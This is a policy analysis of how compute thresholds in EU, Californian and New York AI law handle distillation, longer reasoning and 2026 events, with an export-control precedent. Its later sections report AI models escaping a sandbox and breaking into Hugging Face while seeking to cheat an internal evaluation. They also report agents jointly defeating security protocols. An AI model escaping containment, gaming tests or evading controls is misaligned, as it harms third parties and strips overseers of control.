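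In practice the warning can be shorter than the formula predicts, because developers do not all start with the same methods. For Grok 3, which took an estimated 4.6×10^26 operations to train, the formula predicts a warning of 4.5 to 17 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of benchmark scores about a week later, and Epoch estimates that its training took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 operations. Grok 4 passed a score of 65 on Scher's index in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so less than three months later with training compute below even the European threshold. These cases make it risky to count on a warning of a year or more, although a similar average on ten benchmarks does not prove that two models are equally dangerous.

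The leaders also do not use more compute with every new model. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though it expected GPT-6 to reverse this. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 operations. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold of 10^26 when it came out, despite matching Grok 4. But an error of the usual size in that estimate could put GPT-4.5 above the threshold, and then GPT-5 might have been above it too.

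## Do the definitions reach distilled models and models that think longer?

A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Either method can improve performance by far more than the extra training compute suggests. A threshold that counts only the operations used to train a model therefore misses most of the gain from the stronger model's outputs and all of the gain from longer reasoning.

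### What a student learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the 2015 version by Hinton and colleagues, in which the student copied the probabilities that an image classifier gave to each possible label. With language models, developers now commonly fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers, including its reasoning steps. Anyone who can send the teacher questions can do this without seeing its weights.

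The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early demonstration in January 2025. Alongside its reasoning model R1, it published six smaller models, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples that it had produced largely with R1. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports these scores, as percentages:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
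| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest student in the table scored roughly nine-tenths as high as its teacher, and the smallest scored between a quarter and a half as high. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model using reinforcement learning without a teacher, and that version scored only 47% on the mathematics test.

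The distillation itself took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once took about 8×10^20 operations, roughly a four-thousandth of what R1's pretraining took. But the student was built on Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND approximation, that took about 3.5×10^24 operations, slightly more than R1's own pretraining. Distillation saved the compute otherwise needed to learn to reason well, but the base model still had to be pretrained. The example shows how well abilities transfer, but it isn't a case of a model escaping the law, because both teacher and student are well below the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

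More recent results are mixed. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the worked steps. On the harder MATH benchmark, the model reached just 12% to 16% with the reasoning, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone.

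Distillation can also make a student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared student models distilled from two teachers, one with short explanations and one with long ones, on 15 reasoning tasks. Distillation consistently helped on ten tasks, but on the other five, at least one student scored lower than it had before distillation. These experiments used Qwen models from 2024, and newer students may do better.

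*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher's behaviour. It criticises the common assumption that a student model with the same headline score as its teacher has kept the teacher's relevant capabilities. Regulators can't tell which capabilities a student has kept without testing it. A student that matches its teacher in mathematics may have lost most of the teacher's knowledge of biology, while one with a mediocre average score may have kept the one ability that worries the government.

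### Is the student covered?

| Law or order | When it covers the student |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, student and teacher from the same provider | Probably whenever it covers the teacher, unless the student had its own large pretraining run |
| EU AI Act, student from another company | If the student's own total exceeds 10^25, if it matches the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it |
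| California, Illinois, and New York as amended | If the student's own training exceeds 10^26 |
| New York's RAISE Act as first signed | Also if the student learned from a frontier model, had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million in compute |
| Executive Order 14409 | If the student's cyber capabilities meet the classified standard |

The European Commission's guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they treat everything a provider develops downstream of a large pretraining run as the same model. If a provider shrinks its flagship model and uses distillation to restore the lost performance, the small version is part of the flagship's lifecycle, and the systemic-risk duties apply to both. A student model that the provider pretrains separately is harder to classify, because that pretraining could begin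 a new lifecycle.

A student model that is separate from its parent needs its own compute total. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model, even where the parent "coincides with the concerned model", but includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public. Under a literal reading, the developer of a model trained on its own earlier outputs could leave the original pretraining out of the model's total. The Commission presumably meant only that nobody should count that pretraining twice.

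The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) advises that compute totals for distilled and quantised versions must take into account the compute used for the original model. That is right for a quantised model, which has the same weights stored with less precision, but for a distilled model it contradicts the Commission's annex. A company that followed this advice for a distilled model would overstate its compute total, perhaps greatly.

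In California's SB 53 and New York's amended law, the "material modifications" that count towards the compute total are changes that a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". If a student model starts from a trimmed copy of its teacher's weights, the teacher is the preceding model and its training compute counts. But a developer who trains the student only on the teacher's answers has not modified the teacher, so the preceding model is the student as it was before distillation, and the teacher's 10^26 operations don't count.

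A court could stretch "material modifications" to cover learning from outputs, but the rest of the sentence makes this difficult. New York's legislature also evidently thought distillation needed its own clause, because it wrote one, though it later removed the clause.

### New York's distillation clause

The RAISE bill contained a distillation clause from the start. In the text that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, any model made by distilling a frontier model was also a frontier model, however little it cost. To count as a large developer, though, a developer had to have spent more than $5 million on one frontier model.

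Legislators then moved the $5 million figure out of the definition of a large developer. The final version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a distilled model only if its compute cost exceeded that sum. This explains why law firms disagreed about the figure. Cooley's account of the large-developer test matches the bill as introduced, while the firms that connected the figure with distillation described the signed text.

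The final clause would have covered less than it seems to. It defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student model as large as its teacher. It probably also excluded a student trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher model scoring its outputs, since researchers don't usually call that supervised learning. The bill did not specify how similar the capabilities had to be. R1's 32-billion-parameter student might well have met that requirement, but its smallest student almost certainly would not have.

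The teacher also had to qualify as a frontier model based on its own compute and cost. A student of a student was therefore not covered, even if its abilities came indirectly from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7×10^24, so the clause lowered the threshold for distilled models to around a fourteenth of the usual one. But the Act measured cost by the "final training run". If that meant only the fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, a student like DeepSeek's would have cost about $500. Even with its pretraining included, it would have cost less than $2.5 million.

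The Act's duties also applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that spent $20 million on a single student model would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties under the Act. In practice, the clause mainly reached smaller models made by companies that had already trained a large one. Those companies are also the best able to test them.

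The clause is not in the law that will apply in New York from 1 January 2027. The replacement text, New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and defined a frontier model without mentioning distillation. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) records that the Senate's version replaced the Assembly's and became law on 27 March 2026. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the governor signed it, so the clause may have been in force for about a week.

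### When another company trained the teacher

A company that distills another company's model often cannot know how much compute was used to train that teacher model. How much this matters depends on the law. It doesn't matter in California, where the teacher's training compute counts only if the student inherits the teacher's weights.

In the EU, the company can ignore the teacher's training but has to estimate the compute the teacher used to write the answers. The estimate depends on how many parameters the teacher uses for each token, which the seller may also keep secret. For a data set like DeepSeek's, with about 4 billion tokens, the uncertainty hardly matters. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need 8×10^20 operations to write it, and one with a trillion would need 8×10^21, still less than a thousandth of the European threshold. But for 10 trillion tokens of private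 text, the same two teachers would need 2×10^24 and 2×10^25 operations, and the second figure exceeds the threshold by itself.

The Commission's fallback values for unknown compute don't solve this problem because they apply to companies that modify someone else's model, and training a separate student on a teacher's answers doesn't modify the teacher. If a company fine-tunes an existing open-weight model on those answers, the one-third rule compares the fine-tuning compute with the compute used to train that open-weight model and leaves out the teacher's.

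Under New York's original clause, a student model's status as a frontier model would have depended on whether its teacher had exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. The Act had no fallback for a developer that could not find this out. Outside estimates often would not have settled the question, since for a model such as GPT-4.5 they are too rough to show whether it crossed the compute threshold. A workable clause would need to require developers of teacher models to disclose whether those models qualify, or to test the student directly.

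### The disputes of 2026

American companies and agencies repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in 2026. In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

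China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the complaint that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get access to the teacher model.

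The definitions of frontier and general-purpose models matter little to this argument, since none of them depends on whether a developer obtained its training data honestly. Distillation on the alleged scale would also add little compute toward their thresholds. If each of the 16 million replies had 2,000 tokens and came from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them all would take about 6×10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

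A developer also can't always tell whose outputs it has used. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies can buy conversations with a model from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct access. A clause that depends on which model was the teacher would be difficult to apply to such data, especially if the data mixed answers from several models.

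The disputes matter more for thresholds if distillation helps open-weight models stay close to the best closed ones. The gap can be short. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed a benchmark score less than three months after Grok 4 did, though open models still trailed the most advanced American ones in 2026, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues. EconoTimes points out that the allegations do not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Some of the catching up surely comes from the developers' own improved methods.

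Whatever the cause, a short gap weakens the case for watching only the largest training runs. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can fine-tune the model, distil it again or run it on their own machines. A capability test like the one in Executive Order 14409 could in principle cover a strong student model regardless of how it was trained, but the White House reportedly exempts open-weight models from its review.

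### Thinking longer

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a prompt, and it grows with the length of the output. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 10^16, a hundred times as many. A model can also attempt a problem many times and choose the best or most common answer. This extra computation often improves the result without changing the model's parameters.

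Longer answers do not add to the model's legal compute total. A recital of the AI Act limits cumulative compute to work that enhances a model before deployment, and the American state laws count training and modifications. Ten billion of those longer answers would use another 10^26 operations, as many as the American threshold, without changing the model's legal status. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice do not address inference.

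Researchers have measured how far inference compute can replace training compute, most cleanly in games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex with different amounts of compute and varied how long they searched before each move. A program trained with a tenth as much compute as another could play equally well by using about 15 times as much compute per move.

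Language models show a similar effect. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared models given equal total compute on mathematics problems. Extra inference let a smaller model beat one about 14 times larger on problems the smaller model could already sometimes solve, but more pretraining worked better on the hardest problems.

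Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, and the saving they assume is generous. At the trade-off Jones found in Hex, cutting training compute by a factor of 100 would require about 225 times as much compute per move, and nobody has shown that this rate holds for dangerous capabilities in large language models. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason well at length, and that training counts towards the total.

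A high cost per answer would limit how many people use a model this way, but it protects less against misuse. Someone looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software may need only a few good answers and be willing to pay for them. The person who decides how long the model thinks may also have no connection with its developer. Ansari stresses that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it, and with open weights, anyone with enough hardware can choose how long the model thinks.

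Rules based on capability can account for inference, but they need to specify how much computation a model may use when tested. Under the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. A model might do so with an hour to think but fall well short with ten seconds, and Article 3(64) does not specify which result counts. The Commission advises providers that contest their classification to state the context length they expect the model to use. Context length limits how much a model can write in one go, so it gives the Commission some idea of how long the model can reason.

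New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, addressed the problem more directly. It required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer tested whether a frontier model could become more dangerous if someone ran it "with increased computational resources" or used it to create another frontier model. The threshold stayed the same, but developers of covered models had to consider both longer reasoning and distillation before release. The amended Act has no such requirement. Large developers must assess catastrophic risk under frameworks they write themselves, and they can decide how much inference compute to use in their tests.

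## What did the thresholds catch and miss in 2026?

Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning can all keep a capable model below a compute threshold. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the threshold of 10^26 operations. In July, two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and California's SB 53 did not require a report. The lack of a reporting requirement probably had little to do with compute.

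### Most Claude models stayed below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". He credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. At about the same time, Anthropic published an article by Jared Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that showed the company's models' pretraining loss over time. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 scaling-laws study that the 6ND approximation comes from.

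The count includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. It therefore covers the main items that SB 53 names. The discussion also quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Anthropic did not give a compute total for each model or name the exceptions. Readers can't work out either from the loss chart, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains. Two models with the same loss could have very different compute totals under the law if one of them had much more reinforcement learning afterwards.

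It is also unclear whether the count includes synthetic data, or whether a later version's figure includes the training of the version it was built from. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have come partly from further pretraining and from distillation of the larger Mythos 5. If so, under SB 53 the total would include the compute originally used to train the weights Opus 4.8 inherited, but not the compute used to train Mythos 5.

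If Anthropic counted training compute roughly as SB 53 does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law, although McCandlish described some of them as having advanced the frontier. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if it has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to models above that threshold. If it has trained such a model, the broader July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered its smaller models too.

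The public may have lost little in practice, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports, called system cards, for models such as Opus 4.7 anyway. But SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from dropping these reports for models below the threshold, nor would it require a competitor with equally efficient methods to publish them.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers the larger of these models. But "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5×10^25, which is well above the EU threshold, or 8×10^24, which is just below it.

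### How far off were the outside estimates?

Some outsiders had expected much higher figures. Earlier in 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Mythos, its model line with especially strong hacking abilities, had taken around 10^27 operations to train. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Mythos's jump in ability might come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

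McCandlish's statement contradicts neither of them, because it concerns most Claude models and Mythos may be an exception. Nesov thinks Mythos and the related Fable models could well be above 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too, but he expects Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If Mythos did take 10^27 operations and the Opus models before it took fewer than 10^26, Todd's explanation of that one jump becomes more plausible.

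The disclosure does conflict with Nesov's own earlier guess that the Opus 4 models started from a training run of 3×10^26 operations. He has since revised several of his assumptions, and the 6ND approximation shows how much difference they make:

| Nesov's guess for Opus 4 models | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
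| Before the disclosure | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0×10^26 |
| After it | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3×10^25 |

The new total is about a quarter of the old one and falls below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Nesov can reconcile either total with his estimate of Anthropic's profit margins by changing his assumption about how efficiently its chips run, so he could not have determined which was right from the margins alone. Even with the lower total, post-training that used more than about 2.7×10^25 operations would take the model past the threshold.

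McCandlish's statement gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but it does not test the estimate directly because the model is from 2025.

His explanation fits at least one earlier outside view. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributed perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. But a legislator can't work out from that share how many operations a particular ability now requires.

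Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and that methods that became available after its pretraining are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match it with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, and any further improvement would let a developer build an equally capable model outside the state laws. Both numbers are guesses, but they are well within the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress.

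backslashN worries more about proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One of them, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments were already watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If developers can train leading models with less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. The disclosure doesn't settle that, since the Claude models with the strongest hacking abilities may be the ones above 10^26.

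### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

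Press accounts suggest different reasons. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which a reader could easily mistake for the compute threshold. Constantin writes that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training, which could give the impression that the problem was their stage of development.

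The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, gave the most specific explanation. It told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This suggests that the reason lies in the law's definition of an incident rather than its compute threshold.

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The text reproduced by AGORA recognises four kinds:

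| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No, the models broke into another company's systems, and there were no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
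| A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury | Only in part, since OpenAI lost control but nobody was reported hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguably |

The clause on deception comes closest to covering the hack. It exempts tests only if they were designed to provoke such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to see whether they would escape. But exploiting a security flaw does not obviously deceive the developer, and someone would also have to judge that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A broader reading might have covered the hack, but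 the state evidently did not adopt one.

Compute could also have put the incident outside the reporting duty, which applies only to frontier models. An escape by a model trained with 9×10^25 operations would not be reportable, however serious it was. None of these accounts gives the compute of the two OpenAI models, but the state did not need it to reach its conclusion, because an incident outside the definition isn't reportable regardless of the model's training compute.

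SB 53 could have covered the models even though OpenAI had not released them, because the law also applies to internal use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large frontier developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months. It is less clear whether the law covers a model partway through training, since its training may not yet have used 10^26 operations.

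Lawmakers narrowed the definition while considering SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they limited the duty to report hacking to cases with physical harm, and that New York's bill went further. In the enacted text, though, the hacking clause concerns attacks on a model's weights, so removing its injury condition would not clearly have covered a model that attacks someone else. Removing that condition from the clause on loss of control would have covered such a model, provided the model was above the 10^26 threshold.

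The EU's rules might not have required a report either, although their compute threshold is lower. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines a definition of a serious incident in the AI Act and finds only one plausible ground for counting the hack as one, serious harm to property. The Act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects, and the hack damaged none. The EU's Code of Practice does ask companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, so a signatory might have had to report the hack.

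### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener wanted instead

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. Constantin describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes.

OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would probably fit, since the definition does not require an injury. Neither an escape that stayed within the developer's own network nor an attack that destroyed another company's data without exposing it would fit. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to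 stop models from getting around internal controls.

These changes would leave the 10^26 threshold in place. To monitor a model from the start of training, a developer would have to treat it as a frontier model based on its planned compute. SB 53 already includes planned compute in its definition of a frontier developer, but not in its definition of a frontier model.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to Pho. He has a good argument about the definition of an incident. Under a late version of SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a covered model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. However, this rule would have applied to the two OpenAI models only if they also passed the bill's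 compute and cost tests.

### California's November report

Newsom commissioned new recommendations in September. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) mentions AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols at AI companies. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November.

Its main recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (listed in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of the listed recommendations changes or replaces the 10^26 threshold.

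The phrase "all AI companies" could greatly affect coverage. Taken literally, it would apply the baseline standards to the small developers that SB 53 was meant to spare, regardless of how much compute they use. If it means only the companies and models that SB 53 already covers, most of the 2026 Claude models would remain outside. The announcement also calls for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and a bill would have to define "powerful". The report's recommendations do not respond to Anthropic's disclosure, which came more than two weeks later.

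*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. It also urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A better definition of an incident would help with that, but by itself would not cover a similar hack by a model below 10^26. Lowering the threshold would cover more models but would not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable, so California would need both changes to be sure of a report on the next such incident.

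### What the thresholds caught

It is harder to document what the thresholds achieved, partly because SB 53 keeps much of the evidence out of public view. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Its page on the internal assessments explains the duty to submit summaries but doesn't name any company that has complied. An outsider who hears nothing about a model cannot tell whether its developer had no incident to report, failed to report one, or had no duty to report because the model was below 10^26 operations.

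Published frameworks are easier to find, but they don't show that the threshold caused anyone to write them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks in 2023, before any of the state laws existed. According to Constantin, OpenAI is now rewriting its framework because of the escapes, not because a model crossed 10^26. But under SB 53, a large frontier developer can now face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a framework or follow it. The law probably has the most effect on companies that would otherwise have published nothing, but counting published frameworks doesn't reveal which companies those are.

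There is some evidence that the 10^26 threshold worked roughly as a first filter should. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, it covered the Claude models with the most worrying cyber abilities and left out many of the less capable ones. But he inferred this from a statement about "most" models, and Anthropic could confirm or refute it by publishing the total training compute for each model.

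The EU may eventually provide a clearer record. Since August 2025, providers have had to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The list would show which developers the rules had reached, but it would show how many of them the compute threshold had caught only if it gave the reason for each classification.

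## Can a legal definition be kept in step with the technology?

All the training-compute thresholds now in force still have their original values. American export controls on fast computers once relied on a similar threshold, and officials revised it repeatedly between 1994 and 2006. They found it much easier to change the threshold's value than the metric it was based on.

### The supercomputer precedent

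In 1992, exporters needed a licence from the US Commerce Department for any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a briefing for Congress. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons programmes. MTOPS measured speed, like FLOP per second, whereas the AI thresholds count total operations. In both cases, officials used computation as a proxy for danger.

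The Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Computers* (February 1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, so the later rows of this table give the limit for a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

| Rule or announcement | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | All exports |
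| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in the group |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in the group |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in the group |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in the group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in the group |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in the group |
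| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | All buyers in the group, with a new unit |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, although the first and last rows cover different exports. Without the increases, the limit would soon have covered nearly every computer on sale. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

Congress made one of the export thresholds harder to change. Under the 1996 rules, exporters judged for themselves whether a foreign buyer was civilian, and in 1997 several of them shipped computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military users. *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), the record of an October 1999 hearing of the House Committee on Armed Services, describes the response. From February 1998, companies had to notify Commerce before exporting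 any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and federal agencies had ten days to object. The president could raise this threshold only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months.

By the time of the hearing, ordinary desktop computers had passed 2,000 MTOPS. Hoydysh (1999), who spoke for a coalition of computer companies, put Apple's Power Mac G4 at 2,775 MTOPS and an IBM Aptiva at 2,130. Reinsch (1999), the official in charge of export controls, complained in *High Performance Computer Export Policy* that the law made his staff inspect every such machine after delivery, including laptops. At least one American company had decided not to sell its faster PCs in the affected countries for the time being.

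President Clinton announced higher export limits for high-performance computers on 1 July 1999. Commerce had the authority to change the licence limit for civilian buyers, and raised it on 3 August through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). It did not have to seek the usual public comments because export controls count as a military or foreign affairs function. The level for notices was set by statute, so its increase to 6,500 MTOPS could not take effect until 23 January 2000, nearly seven months after the announcement. Hoydysh (2000) told a Senate committee that a new product in the industry typically had a life cycle of three months, and that the House of Representatives had voted 415 to 8 in May 2000 to shorten the wait to 60 days.

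The outdated limit still did some good. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 938 proposed exports from the first 13 months of the notice system. Agencies demanded a licence application for 101 of them. They denied six and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales too. Gary Milhollin, who directed a project against the spread of nuclear weapons, told the committee that the system had worked "brilliantly". One of his examples was a computer that an American company had wanted to sell to the operator of India's plutonium-producing reactors. A limit low enough to catch laptops gave officials a chance to look at the buyer, which is roughly how a first filter should work. But the share of pointless notices was bound to grow as PCs got faster.

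The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) acknowledged that no definitive line separated militarily useful computers from others. The administration set the limit at 6,500 MTOPS because slower machines were too widely available to control. Reinsch added that the United States had built the weapons then in its arsenal with computers below 1,000 MTOPS. The limit therefore depended on which computers were widely available, and raising it did not show whether the newly exempt ones were safe.

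The unit, MTOPS, was also becoming meaningless. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people could link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A government-commissioned study had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. GAO recommended a panel of experts in 2000, Commerce convened one in 2004, and an international agreement on a new formula followed in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the formula into effect in April 2006. Replacing the unit took more than ten years from the 1995 study, and the government changed the limit six times in that period.

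Changing the unit did not give officials a better reason for the number they chose. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over the other values they had considered. Since 2002, Commerce had attached extensive conditions to licences for 29 computers. Under the new limit, companies could export 28 of them without a licence or conditions.

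The precedent probably makes updating look easier than it will be for AI. Nearly every change raised the limit, and computer companies lobbied for the increases. If better training methods make models below a compute threshold dangerous, a regulator will have to lower the threshold and impose new duties on companies that had none.

### Who can change the AI thresholds?

| Who | What they can change | How | How long it takes |
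|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Compute thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | Delegated act | Drafting, then three months for the Parliament or Council to object, or six if either asks |
| California's Department of Technology | Nothing itself | Yearly recommendation to the legislature | As long as the legislature takes to pass a bill |
| A US federal agency, if Congress authorised it | Whatever the statute allows | Regulation | Several months to several years |

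The Commission has the quickest procedure for changing its threshold, but this is of limited use unless someone decides what the new figure should be. The Commission left the threshold at 10^25 for at least the first two years.

California's first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027. Even if the legislature accepts it promptly, a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. A recommendation still creates a public record that the definition is out of date, which could embarrass a legislature that ignores it.

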